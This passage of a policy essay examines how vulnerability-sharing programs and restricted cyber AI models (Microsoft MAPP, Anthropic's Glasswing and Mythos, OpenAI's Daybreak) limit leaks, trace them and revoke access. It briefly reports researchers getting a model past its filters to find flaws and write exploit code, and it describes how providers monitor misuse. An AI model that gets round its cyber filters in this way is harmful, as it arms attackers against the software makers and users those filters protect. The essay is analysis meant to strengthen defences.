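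Microsoft's stated criteria for ANS are experience, effective protections and a commitment to sharing data, and do not mention the number of customers. If Microsoft also considered that number, the partners that protect the most people would get the longest notice, but large security firms would gain another advantage over small ones.

### The size of the group

If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of *n* partners leaks that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

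| Partners | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of partners that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 81 (MAPP in April 2021) | 56% | 0.8 |
| 200 (roughly Project Glasswing since June 2026) | 87% | 2 |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and nobody outside these programs has the data to replace it with a real one. In practice, risks vary between partners and are linked. One government could put pressure on a dozen partners in the same month, or one thief could exploit the same weakness in software that many of them run. Linked risks cause leaks to cluster, which makes both a year with no leaks and a year with several more likely. The last column of the table still holds when risks are linked. At the same average risk per partner, doubling the group doubles the average number that leak.

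The best response changes when some partners are much more likely to leak than others, because vetting that can find those partners greatly reduces the risk. If 80 of MAPP's 81 partners each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking and the remaining one had a 41 percent chance, the average would still be 1 percent, and the chance of at least one leak would be about 60 percent. Removing that single partner would lower it to 33 percent, the same level as cutting a group of 81 partners with a 1 percent chance each to 40.

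When it can't, tiers still help. If Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to ten partners instead of 81, the chance of the code leaking would fall from 56 to 10 percent under the original assumptions, and the other 71 could still receive a description. The ten would have to protect enough customers, or improve the guidance enough, to make up for what the others lose by not having the code.

The calculation fits MAPP better than the findings from a trusted-access scheme. MAPP partners in the same tier presumably receive the same guidance, so one leak exposes the whole month's flaws. Glasswing partners mostly search different code and hold different findings. A leak is more likely with 200 partners than with 50, but it would expose a smaller part of the findings, as long as partners don't share theirs with each other. Access to the model is not divided this way, because each partner's login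 opens the same model.

### Using a restricted model on customers' behalf

Limiting what a partner receives does little if the partner can pass it all on. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, published in June 2026, allowed only approved internal users to use the relaxed models, and only for approved internal work. An organization could not resell its access, build it into a product or pass customers' requests through to the model. It also had to reserve a separate workspace for this work and could not use that workspace to power applications for customers.

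The separate workspace prevents accidental sharing. Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot from the same OpenAI account that its security team uses. If the relaxed safeguards apply to the whole account, a stranger using the chatbot might get help that OpenAI meant only for the security team. A request from anyone outside the team is also easier to notice in a workspace that only the team can open.

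Internal use helps only organizations with the staff to take advantage of it, which is a large drawback. A small clinic is unlikely to employ anyone who could test an exploit, and would probably never apply for access. But it may already pay a security company to protect its computers.

The same month, OpenAI therefore opened its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The program lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell, whereas approved organizations had until then mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*). Customers benefit from the model, but only the vendors can use it directly (ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*). The ban on onward access still applied to everyone else in TAC.

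OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways for vendors to limit what customers receive. In a product integration, the vendor builds approved functions into its software, and customers see selected results. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff operate the model and give customers the outcome. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the proposed repairs. Palo Alto Networks uses Daybreak to test possible routes into a customer's systems. Cisco is testing both Blue and Red access in scanners that look for hidden threats in add-ons for AI agents.

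MAPP has had a similar division since 2008, in which partners' customers receive only the detection rules, not the guidance. A customer who studies a rule may learn something about the flaw, but much less than the partner knows.

Selling a model's results has its own risks. OpenAI has vetted the vendor but not the vendor's customers, and a customer could order a scan of somebody else's network. In its public description, OpenAI asks for safeguards, monitoring and human review, but gives no rule for checking that customers own what they want scanned. The reports are also sensitive, because a useful report has to explain how an attacker could get in, and an attacker who obtained the report could follow it.

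Misuse may also be harder for OpenAI to detect when requests come through a vendor's product. OpenAI can connect a suspicious request from a company's own analyst to an approved organization working on its own systems, but if the request comes through a vendor, OpenAI may know only that one of the vendor's thousands of customers triggered it. The vendor has to keep records that link each request to a customer, and someone has to review them.

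The vendor also collects a list of all its customers' weaknesses. An intruder at a large vendor could find the unfixed flaws of many hospitals, whereas a hospital that uses TAC internally holds only its own. The vendor-sec break-in exposed many software distributors at once for the same reason. Vendors could reduce this risk by storing each customer's results separately and deleting them once the customer fixes the flaws.

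A managed service is probably safer for the most dangerous work, because a trained person can question an odd request before running it. But the service can grow only as fast as the vendor can hire. An automated product can serve thousands of customers that analysts wouldn't have time for, and is reasonable if those customers can choose only from fixed tasks, such as scanning a server whose ownership the vendor has confirmed.

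### Sharing the flaws that a model finds

Rules on access don't determine what a partner may do with the flaws it finds. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. But confidentiality terms in its agreements kept partners from freely sharing what they had learned.

Anthropic relaxed those terms in May. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* credits the news to The Wall Street Journal. Babu's May 18 Reuters report, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), includes a statement from Anthropic. Partners may now generally say that they belong to Glasswing. They may also share findings, best practices, tools or code from the program at their own discretion, including with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source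 maintainers, the media and the public.

According to Anthropic's spokesperson, Glasswing never had its own non-disclosure agreement, and the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried about becoming targets for attackers. Both concerns were reasonable in April, when attackers who knew the members' names would have known which companies had Mythos and probably also held lists of unpatched flaws.

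Secrecy could leave other companies at risk. Suppose a bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a free software component that hundreds of other companies also use. If the bank must keep the finding secret, it can protect its own copy, but the other companies won't know they are exposed. Under the new terms, the bank can warn other banks and work with them on a temporary defense.

The permission is broad, though. It covers code as well as descriptions, and the main limit Anthropic mentioned is that partners must follow the norms of responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. Those norms mostly concern when to publish a flaw, often 90 days after it is reported. They give less guidance on how many other organizations may learn of the flaw before then, and any of those organizations could leak it. Openwall has stricter rules for Linux distributors, with a 14-day limit on keeping a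 flaw secret and a requirement to share details only with people who need to know.

The length of the embargo matters as much as the number of people who know about the flaw. With the same invented risk of 1 percent a year per organization, the chance that at least one of 40 organizations leaks is about 9 percent over 90 days and 1.5 percent over 14. A bank that finds a flaw could limit how many people know the full details by sharing them in stages. The component's maker needs all of them, including any code that triggers the flaw. Other users of the component mostly need to know which feature to switch off until the patch arrives. The public can have the details after that.

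Telling other users to switch off a feature points attackers toward the flaw, so a partner may do better to stay silent if the patch is only a few days away. An early warning is easier to justify if the maker needs months to release a patch or if attackers are already using the flaw.

### Weaknesses that no single patch can fix

Anthropic and OpenAI have been much more restrictive with some findings of their own. They said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their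 methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The usual 90-day disclosure deadline would work badly here. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so software makers can't patch them. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up their own replacement but still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, with their critical systems done earlier. If they published the details after 90 days, attackers would learn how to exploit the weaknesses while much of the internet still relied on the old mathematics.

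The public has therefore received the advice without the details. The companies support the US government's call to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They say these methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. An organization can follow this advice without knowing the weaknesses, but a MAPP partner in the Entry tier cannot write a good detection rule from a general description.

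However, nobody without access to the findings can check the companies' claim that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies point out that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them fail, and experts can't learn from attempts they can't read about. A small panel of independent cryptographers could examine the work under embargo and publish only its judgment of the danger.

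Telling the US government first also raises the problem that came up with Spectre and Meltdown, since some of its agencies spy on countries that use the same cryptography. The statement mentions no other government. Telling more governments would let them judge the urgency for themselves, but each could also leak the information or have its own reasons to exploit the weaknesses.

The findings may not stay secret for long anyway. Two companies found weaknesses of this kind separately within months, and in their statement they revealed to everyone else that there is something to find. They acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. Restricting the findings can still be worthwhile if it gives organizations more time to replace the old methods and they act quickly enough.

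Both companies are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without them, a user with enough access to a similar model might rediscover the same weaknesses, however well the companies guard their own notes. The safeguards could also hinder cryptographers who test these systems for legitimate reasons, and the statement does not say whether vetted users will be exempt.

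## Revocation: tracing a leak and withdrawing access

If a program cannot tell who leaked a secret, it can restrict every partner, restrict a whole group of them, or carry on as before. The first two options take early protection away from honest firms' customers, and the third lets the leaker keep its access. Revoking a partner's access therefore works well only when the program can trace leaks.

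### Marked copies

A watermark is a mark unique to one recipient's copy. A warning program can add one by making small changes that don't affect a document's meaning or what a piece of code does, such as wording a sentence in one of two ways. Seven such choices give 128 different copies, enough for each of MAPP's 81 partners in 2021 to have its own. If a complete copy appears on a public website, the program can work out who received it.

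One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said in 2021 that Microsoft had used watermarks before and could reintroduce them, according to TechCentral. This implies that Microsoft had stopped at some point. Bloomberg could not establish whether the guidance sent out before the Exchange attacks was watermarked.

A watermark shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. If an intruder steals a partner's files and posts them, the program might blame that partner for the leak. Fragments are also harder to trace. If only three of the seven choices survive in the leaked text, about ten of the 81 partners remain under suspicion. Two dishonest partners could also mix their copies to produce marks that point to an innocent third partner.

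A partner that passes on only the idea of a flaw leaves no text or code to trace. An employee can tell an acquaintance which part of Windows to examine and what kind of mistake to look for, and the resulting exploit will contain none of Microsoft's wording or code. In 2012 the acquaintance would still have had a lot of work to do, but by August 2026 a rough idea was enough for the OCaml maintainer's AI agent. Leakers therefore now have less reason to send a file that could incriminate them.

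A program could detect even a spoken leak by using a decoy. It would describe a made-up flaw to a few suspected partners, then watch for attackers looking for it. But honest partners would waste hours on the decoy and have reason to doubt the next real warning. None of the reports on MAPP mention decoys.

### Partners' own records

During the Exchange inquiry, four partners gave Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity. These logs typically list which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A large transfer to an unfamiliar address an hour after the guidance arrived would be a good lead. But encryption usually hides what a partner sent. A Chinese firm that regularly supplies flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database would connect to the ministry routinely, and the log would not show whether that day's batch included one of Microsoft's flaws.

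The partner also chooses which logs to hand over, so a firm that leaked could leave out the machine it used. Logs that show no leak are therefore weak evidence of innocence. Records of which employees opened the guidance would be more useful, because they could show whether an employee acted without the firm's involvement, as HackerOne's access logs did in 2022. Microsoft could require partners to keep such records as a condition of membership.

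### An AI company's records

An AI company doesn't need to ask users for the most useful logs, because the model runs on the company's computers or a cloud provider's. If details of a flaw leak, the company can search stored sessions for users who had found the flaw. A match gives the company a suspect but doesn't prove that this user leaked the details, since someone else may have found the flaw independently.

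The company can use session records to trace a leak only while it keeps them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires 30 days of data retention for Fable so that it can study attempts to bypass the model's filters, and that it has lost goodwill with customers as a result. The same period applies to business customers of Mythos 5. Thirty days suits Anthropic's stated purpose but is short for tracing leaks of findings, which may stay secret for 90 days. In the earlier example of the accounting program, the analyst found the flaw on day 1 and the patch came out on day 45. If Anthropic had deleted the session after 30 days and the flaw had leaked on day 44, the record would already have been gone for two weeks.

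OpenAI offers some business customers an exemption called Zero Data Retention, which it says keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Organizations approved for TAC have to arrange this exemption separately. An organization with both could use a permissive model without leaving OpenAI any text of its sessions to search.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing checks for customers with Zero Data Retention look at each interaction separately. It therefore previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on August 19. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning signal.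 OpenAI says organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention must now set up the system.

Such a signal could justify suspending an account, but it would not tell OpenAI which flaws the user had found, so OpenAI would not know which software makers to warn. Keeping the full sessions solves that problem but leaves more for an intruder to steal.

### Whom Microsoft has removed

The public record of removals from MAPP is short.

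| Year | Partner | What Microsoft did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DPTech | Removed it | Breach of its non-disclosure agreement |
| 2019 | Huawei | Removed it | US export controls |
| 2020 | Qihoo 360 | Removed it | US export controls |
| 2025 | All partners under mandatory disclosure laws | Gave them less information, later | Their legal duties |

The record is probably incomplete, since Microsoft reportedly removed other partners without announcing it. The sources also disagree about Huawei. The Wire China lists it as removed, but in 2021 Bloomberg counted only two removals, DPTech and Qihoo 360, among at least 13 Chinese participants. Bloomberg may have missed Huawei's removal, or Huawei may have left in some other way.

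Of the three companies, only DPTech lost its place for breaking MAPP's rules. Qihoo 360 seems to have been a good member. In 2019 Microsoft named it among the program's top contributors, alongside Tencent and Palo Alto Networks. A year later the United States put Qihoo 360 under export controls over national security concerns, and Microsoft removed it from the program, according to three people who spoke to Bloomberg.

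When a company leaves a program, others in its corporate group may still have access. The Chinese security company Sangfor used to belong to MAPP, and its subsidiary Sundray was still a member in mid-2025. The Wire China doesn't explain why Sangfor left, and the group may have moved its membership to Sundray. But a program that expels a firm for leaking would need to check whether another company in the same group still receives the same guidance.

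### What a removal deters

A partner tempted to sell Microsoft's guidance must weigh the price against the risk of losing its membership. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, expulsion deters the partner only when membership is worth more than ten times the price. DPTech's removal showed that Microsoft could sometimes identify a leaker, but it was a weaker warning to partners that leaked by word of mouth, because they could expect a much lower chance of getting caught.

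Expulsion is also a weak threat against a partner whose government wants the information, because the firm may lose more by refusing its government than by losing Microsoft's warnings. Experts told The Wire China that Microsoft had limited power to penalize leakers by itself, and that a lasting fix would probably need diplomacy or tougher penalties from Washington. Adam Kozy said he had not really seen China fear American reprisals over such leaks. Penalties from Washington would also require evidence about particular leaks, and Microsoft has published little of it.

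Partners may also doubt that Microsoft would carry out the threat. Microsoft had about $2.9 billion in sales in China in 2020, and Robert Potter, who runs the security firm Internet 2.0, told Bloomberg that the prospect of earning more there could influence whom Microsoft tells about flaws. Microsoft's later decision to restrict its Chinese partners suggests that revenue was not the deciding factor.

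The export-control removals could hardly deter leaks, because the two firms were not removed for their conduct inside MAPP. The 2025 downgrade covered a whole class of partners, and Microsoft published no finding that any of them had leaked. Honest firms in that class lose as much as dishonest ones and cannot regain their head start by behaving well. Membership is now worth less to all of them, so the threat of expulsion is also weaker.

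The downgrade is a form of compartmentalization, so it can still reduce the harm from a leak. Whether it is fair to Chinese partners depends on how far China's reporting rules reach.

### The TAC approvals that OpenAI withdrew

In August 2026, TAC users complained that they had lost access. OpenAI said on its help site that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, which belonged to individuals. It called this its own error, apologized, and did not accuse anyone of misuse.

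OpenAI didn't explain what had gone wrong. Its process had probably approved some accounts without checking them properly, since fixing the fault meant removing people who already had access. Users could apply again, but OpenAI would judge them under its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone's access.

Three users described their experiences in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One lost access after more than a month of use, without an email or any warning. Support confirmed a technical issue, said it had affected a limited number of users, and advised the user to reapply. When the user did, the new check found that the user's identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. Support said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

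Another user could no longer open old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because those conversations relied on the withdrawn model. The third exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support system and never learned the reason. People who quickly got their access back had little reason to post, so it is impossible to tell from the thread how most users fared. But the complaints match OpenAI's description of its process.

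At the time, OpenAI told applicants on a help page that verification did "not support retries or appeals." It later revised the page to let people try again if the verification system offers another attempt, but support still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. A second attempt helps someone who submitted a blurred photo, but not an applicant whom the same faulty check will reject again.

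OpenAI gave much more warning of another change that summer. It first gave individual users until September 1 to add a hardware security key, then extended the deadline to October 1. Anyone who missed it would lose the relaxed safeguards but keep their ChatGPT account and existing chats.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Two months earlier, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic had received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

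Anthropic had released both models three days before. They share one underlying model. The public could use it as Fable 5, with strong filters, and a small group of Glasswing partners could use it as Mythos 5, with fewer filters. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Outlook Business reported that the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

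The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and all of them could write the demonstration code.

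That result had some outside support, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government may have had other, secret evidence. The public case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was especially weak because the Amazon researchers had got around Fable's filters, and the approved users of Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer filters.

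The order affected users very differently:

| User | Before June 12 | After the order | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable 5 | Lost it | Got it back from July 1 |
| Some US organizations in Glasswing | Mythos 5 | Lost it | Got it back between June 26 and June 30 |
| Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | Kept it | Not applicable |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An invitation to use Mythos | Lost the promised access | Was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |

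Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm, kept the older preview, probably because the order covered only the two new models, as heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* pointed out. The article listed ENISA among the participants that lost access. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* had reported that the agency did not have access yet, because the EU first had to arrange suitable safeguards. ENISA therefore lost a promised place, which would have disrupted its work less than losing a tool it already used.

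*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. That explains why the preview stayed available but not why ENISA got no access. If the order didn't affect the preview, Anthropic could apparently have offered it to ENISA. The company may have been reluctant to add a foreign agency while negotiating with Washington, but it declined to comment to Bloomberg.

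Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a group of trusted defenders, while Fable stayed offline, according to Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fable's users had waited closer to three weeks than the two that Bove (2026) described in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

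ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was testing the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) put the delay at three months.

Fable came back with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so public users who had lost access to the model because of the incident got back a more restrictive one.

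### Speed, warning and partial suspension

Microsoft took seven weeks to remove DPTech in 2012. April's Patch Tuesday fell within that period, and none of the reports say whether DPTech received that month's guidance. An AI company can act much faster. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide within hours, and when an organization changes which of its projects may use Daybreak, OpenAI's systems apply the change within about 15 minutes.

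Seven weeks may be a reasonable time to investigate an accusation that could ruin a firm's reputation, but it is a long time to keep sending warnings to a suspected leaker. A program can pause the warnings as soon as it seriously suspects a partner and decide about expulsion later. If the suspicion is wrong, the partner's customers will have lost some early protection, but the program can restore the partner's access without having accused it in public.

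How much warning to give before suspending access depends on the reason. A user who is stealing findings could use the warning to copy the rest. That risk is much lower when the reason is a lapsed subscription or a new security requirement, so a few weeks' notice is reasonable in those cases.

OpenAI's August revocations are a harder case. If its checks had failed, some of the accounts might have belonged to attackers, and OpenAI could not easily know which ones, so revoking access without notice was defensible. But it could still have explained the decision to every user the same day, let them read their old work with an ordinary model, and had a person review the cases of users it had previously approved.

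Suspension need not be total, either. OpenAI lets an organization switch Daybreak on for particular staff and projects, so it should be possible to switch it off just as narrowly. A company could match its response to what it knows:

| What the company knows | A reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| One user has made odd requests | Return that user to ordinary safeguards and ask the organization |
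| An outsider has used a login | Block the login and check the organization's other accounts |
| The organization ignored or hid the misuse | Suspend the whole organization |
| The organization leaked on purpose | Remove it and review its subsidiaries |

Anthropic could not respond so narrowly in June, because the order was based on nationality and the company did not know its users' nationalities. It could collect this information in advance, at least for the few hundred organizations in its most restricted schemes. But that would be intrusive and would make it easier to exclude people for their citizenship alone. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" that depend on foreign staff. JPMorgan Chase cut off its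 Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, heise online reported.

Starting with a small group avoids some of these problems. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its new Sol model at the government's request. Customers who had to wait for it were probably annoyed, but they had not yet built anything on it that a sudden suspension could break.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the user has a rough idea of what went wrong and a way to reach someone who can reverse the decision. OpenAI's users in August said they had neither. Support staff could sympathize and pass on instructions, but they could not see or change the result.

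OpenAI has a reason not to tell rejected applicants which check they failed, because a fraudster could use that information to adjust the next application. It could still name the general category, such as identity, location, account security or conduct, without describing the test. An honest user would then know whether to replace a document or dispute an accusation.

The review should usually come after the suspension, so that a dangerous user doesn't keep access while arguing. It also needs to be fast, because a wrongly suspended researcher who waits two months for an answer may lose a contract. For partners in the highest tiers, where a mistake could interrupt the defense of a power grid or a hospital, a company could promise an answer from a person within a day or two.

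Anthropic asked the government for something similar. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." In practice, it got its models back by negotiating with officials for more than two weeks, and more than a hundred technology executives wrote in support. ENISA and the individual users of Fable had no obvious way to contest a decision that affected them. A small AI company might have struggled too, since it could not count on the same attention from the Commerce Secretary.

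### How much defenders depend on the model

The executives wrote in their letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders." Gloster argued that security teams have limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learn to use the new models fully, and that the suspension shortened that time.

The loss in June was probably modest. Partners had had Mythos 5 for only three days, too little time to build much around it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported that experts had been telling operators of industrial equipment that they didn't need Mythos. That may well be true of a factory that still has old, known weaknesses to fix, but a browser maker that uses the model to search for unknown flaws would find it harder to replace.

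A firm's dependence on a model grows with time, though. After a year, the firm may have rebuilt its testing around the model and let some of its older skills lapse. Customers of security vendors also depend on the model, without having any agreement with the AI company. If OpenAI suspended a vendor in its Daybreak partner program, thousands of organizations could lose a service over something they had no part in.

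Using two suppliers would help, because the companies that belong to both Glasswing and TAC would still have a strong model if only Anthropic suspended them. But a second supplier adds another place from which access or findings could leak, and a government that can restrict one American company can restrict another. An open-weight model is a weaker substitute for an organization that can qualify for only one scheme, but no company or government can switch off a copy the organization already has.

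### Who should hear about a leak

Revoking a user's access cannot take back the findings and exploit code they already have, or the experience they have gained with such models. A software maker can speed up a patch only if it knows that someone dangerous may have the details of the flaw.

After the June order, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identified significant misuse or ways around its filters, and to give them its threat reports before publication. It did not promise the same to software makers or other members of Glasswing. OpenAI has said it would set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents during security tests by outside organizations, which covers only part of the problem. Openwall's rules for its Linux lists go further by requiring a member that causes a leak to tell the others.

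An AI company should tell a product's maker as soon as the company's records suggest that an outsider has found or copied a flaw in the product. If the company waits for certainty, the patch may come too late to help. It should also tell other members of the scheme if the intruder could reach them the same way, for example through a shared contractor. It can usually wait for the patch before telling the public, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

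Each warning also tells more people that a serious flaw exists, and a false alarm may push a maker into releasing a hasty patch that breaks customers' systems. These risks are reasons to tell few people at first and to say how strong the evidence is. Embarrassment is a poor but likely reason for the AI company to delay, so its agreements with members should set a deadline for these warnings.

Software makers also depend on the AI company to search its records. After outsiders used Mythos Preview in April, a software maker could not have found out for itself whether the outsiders had examined its product.
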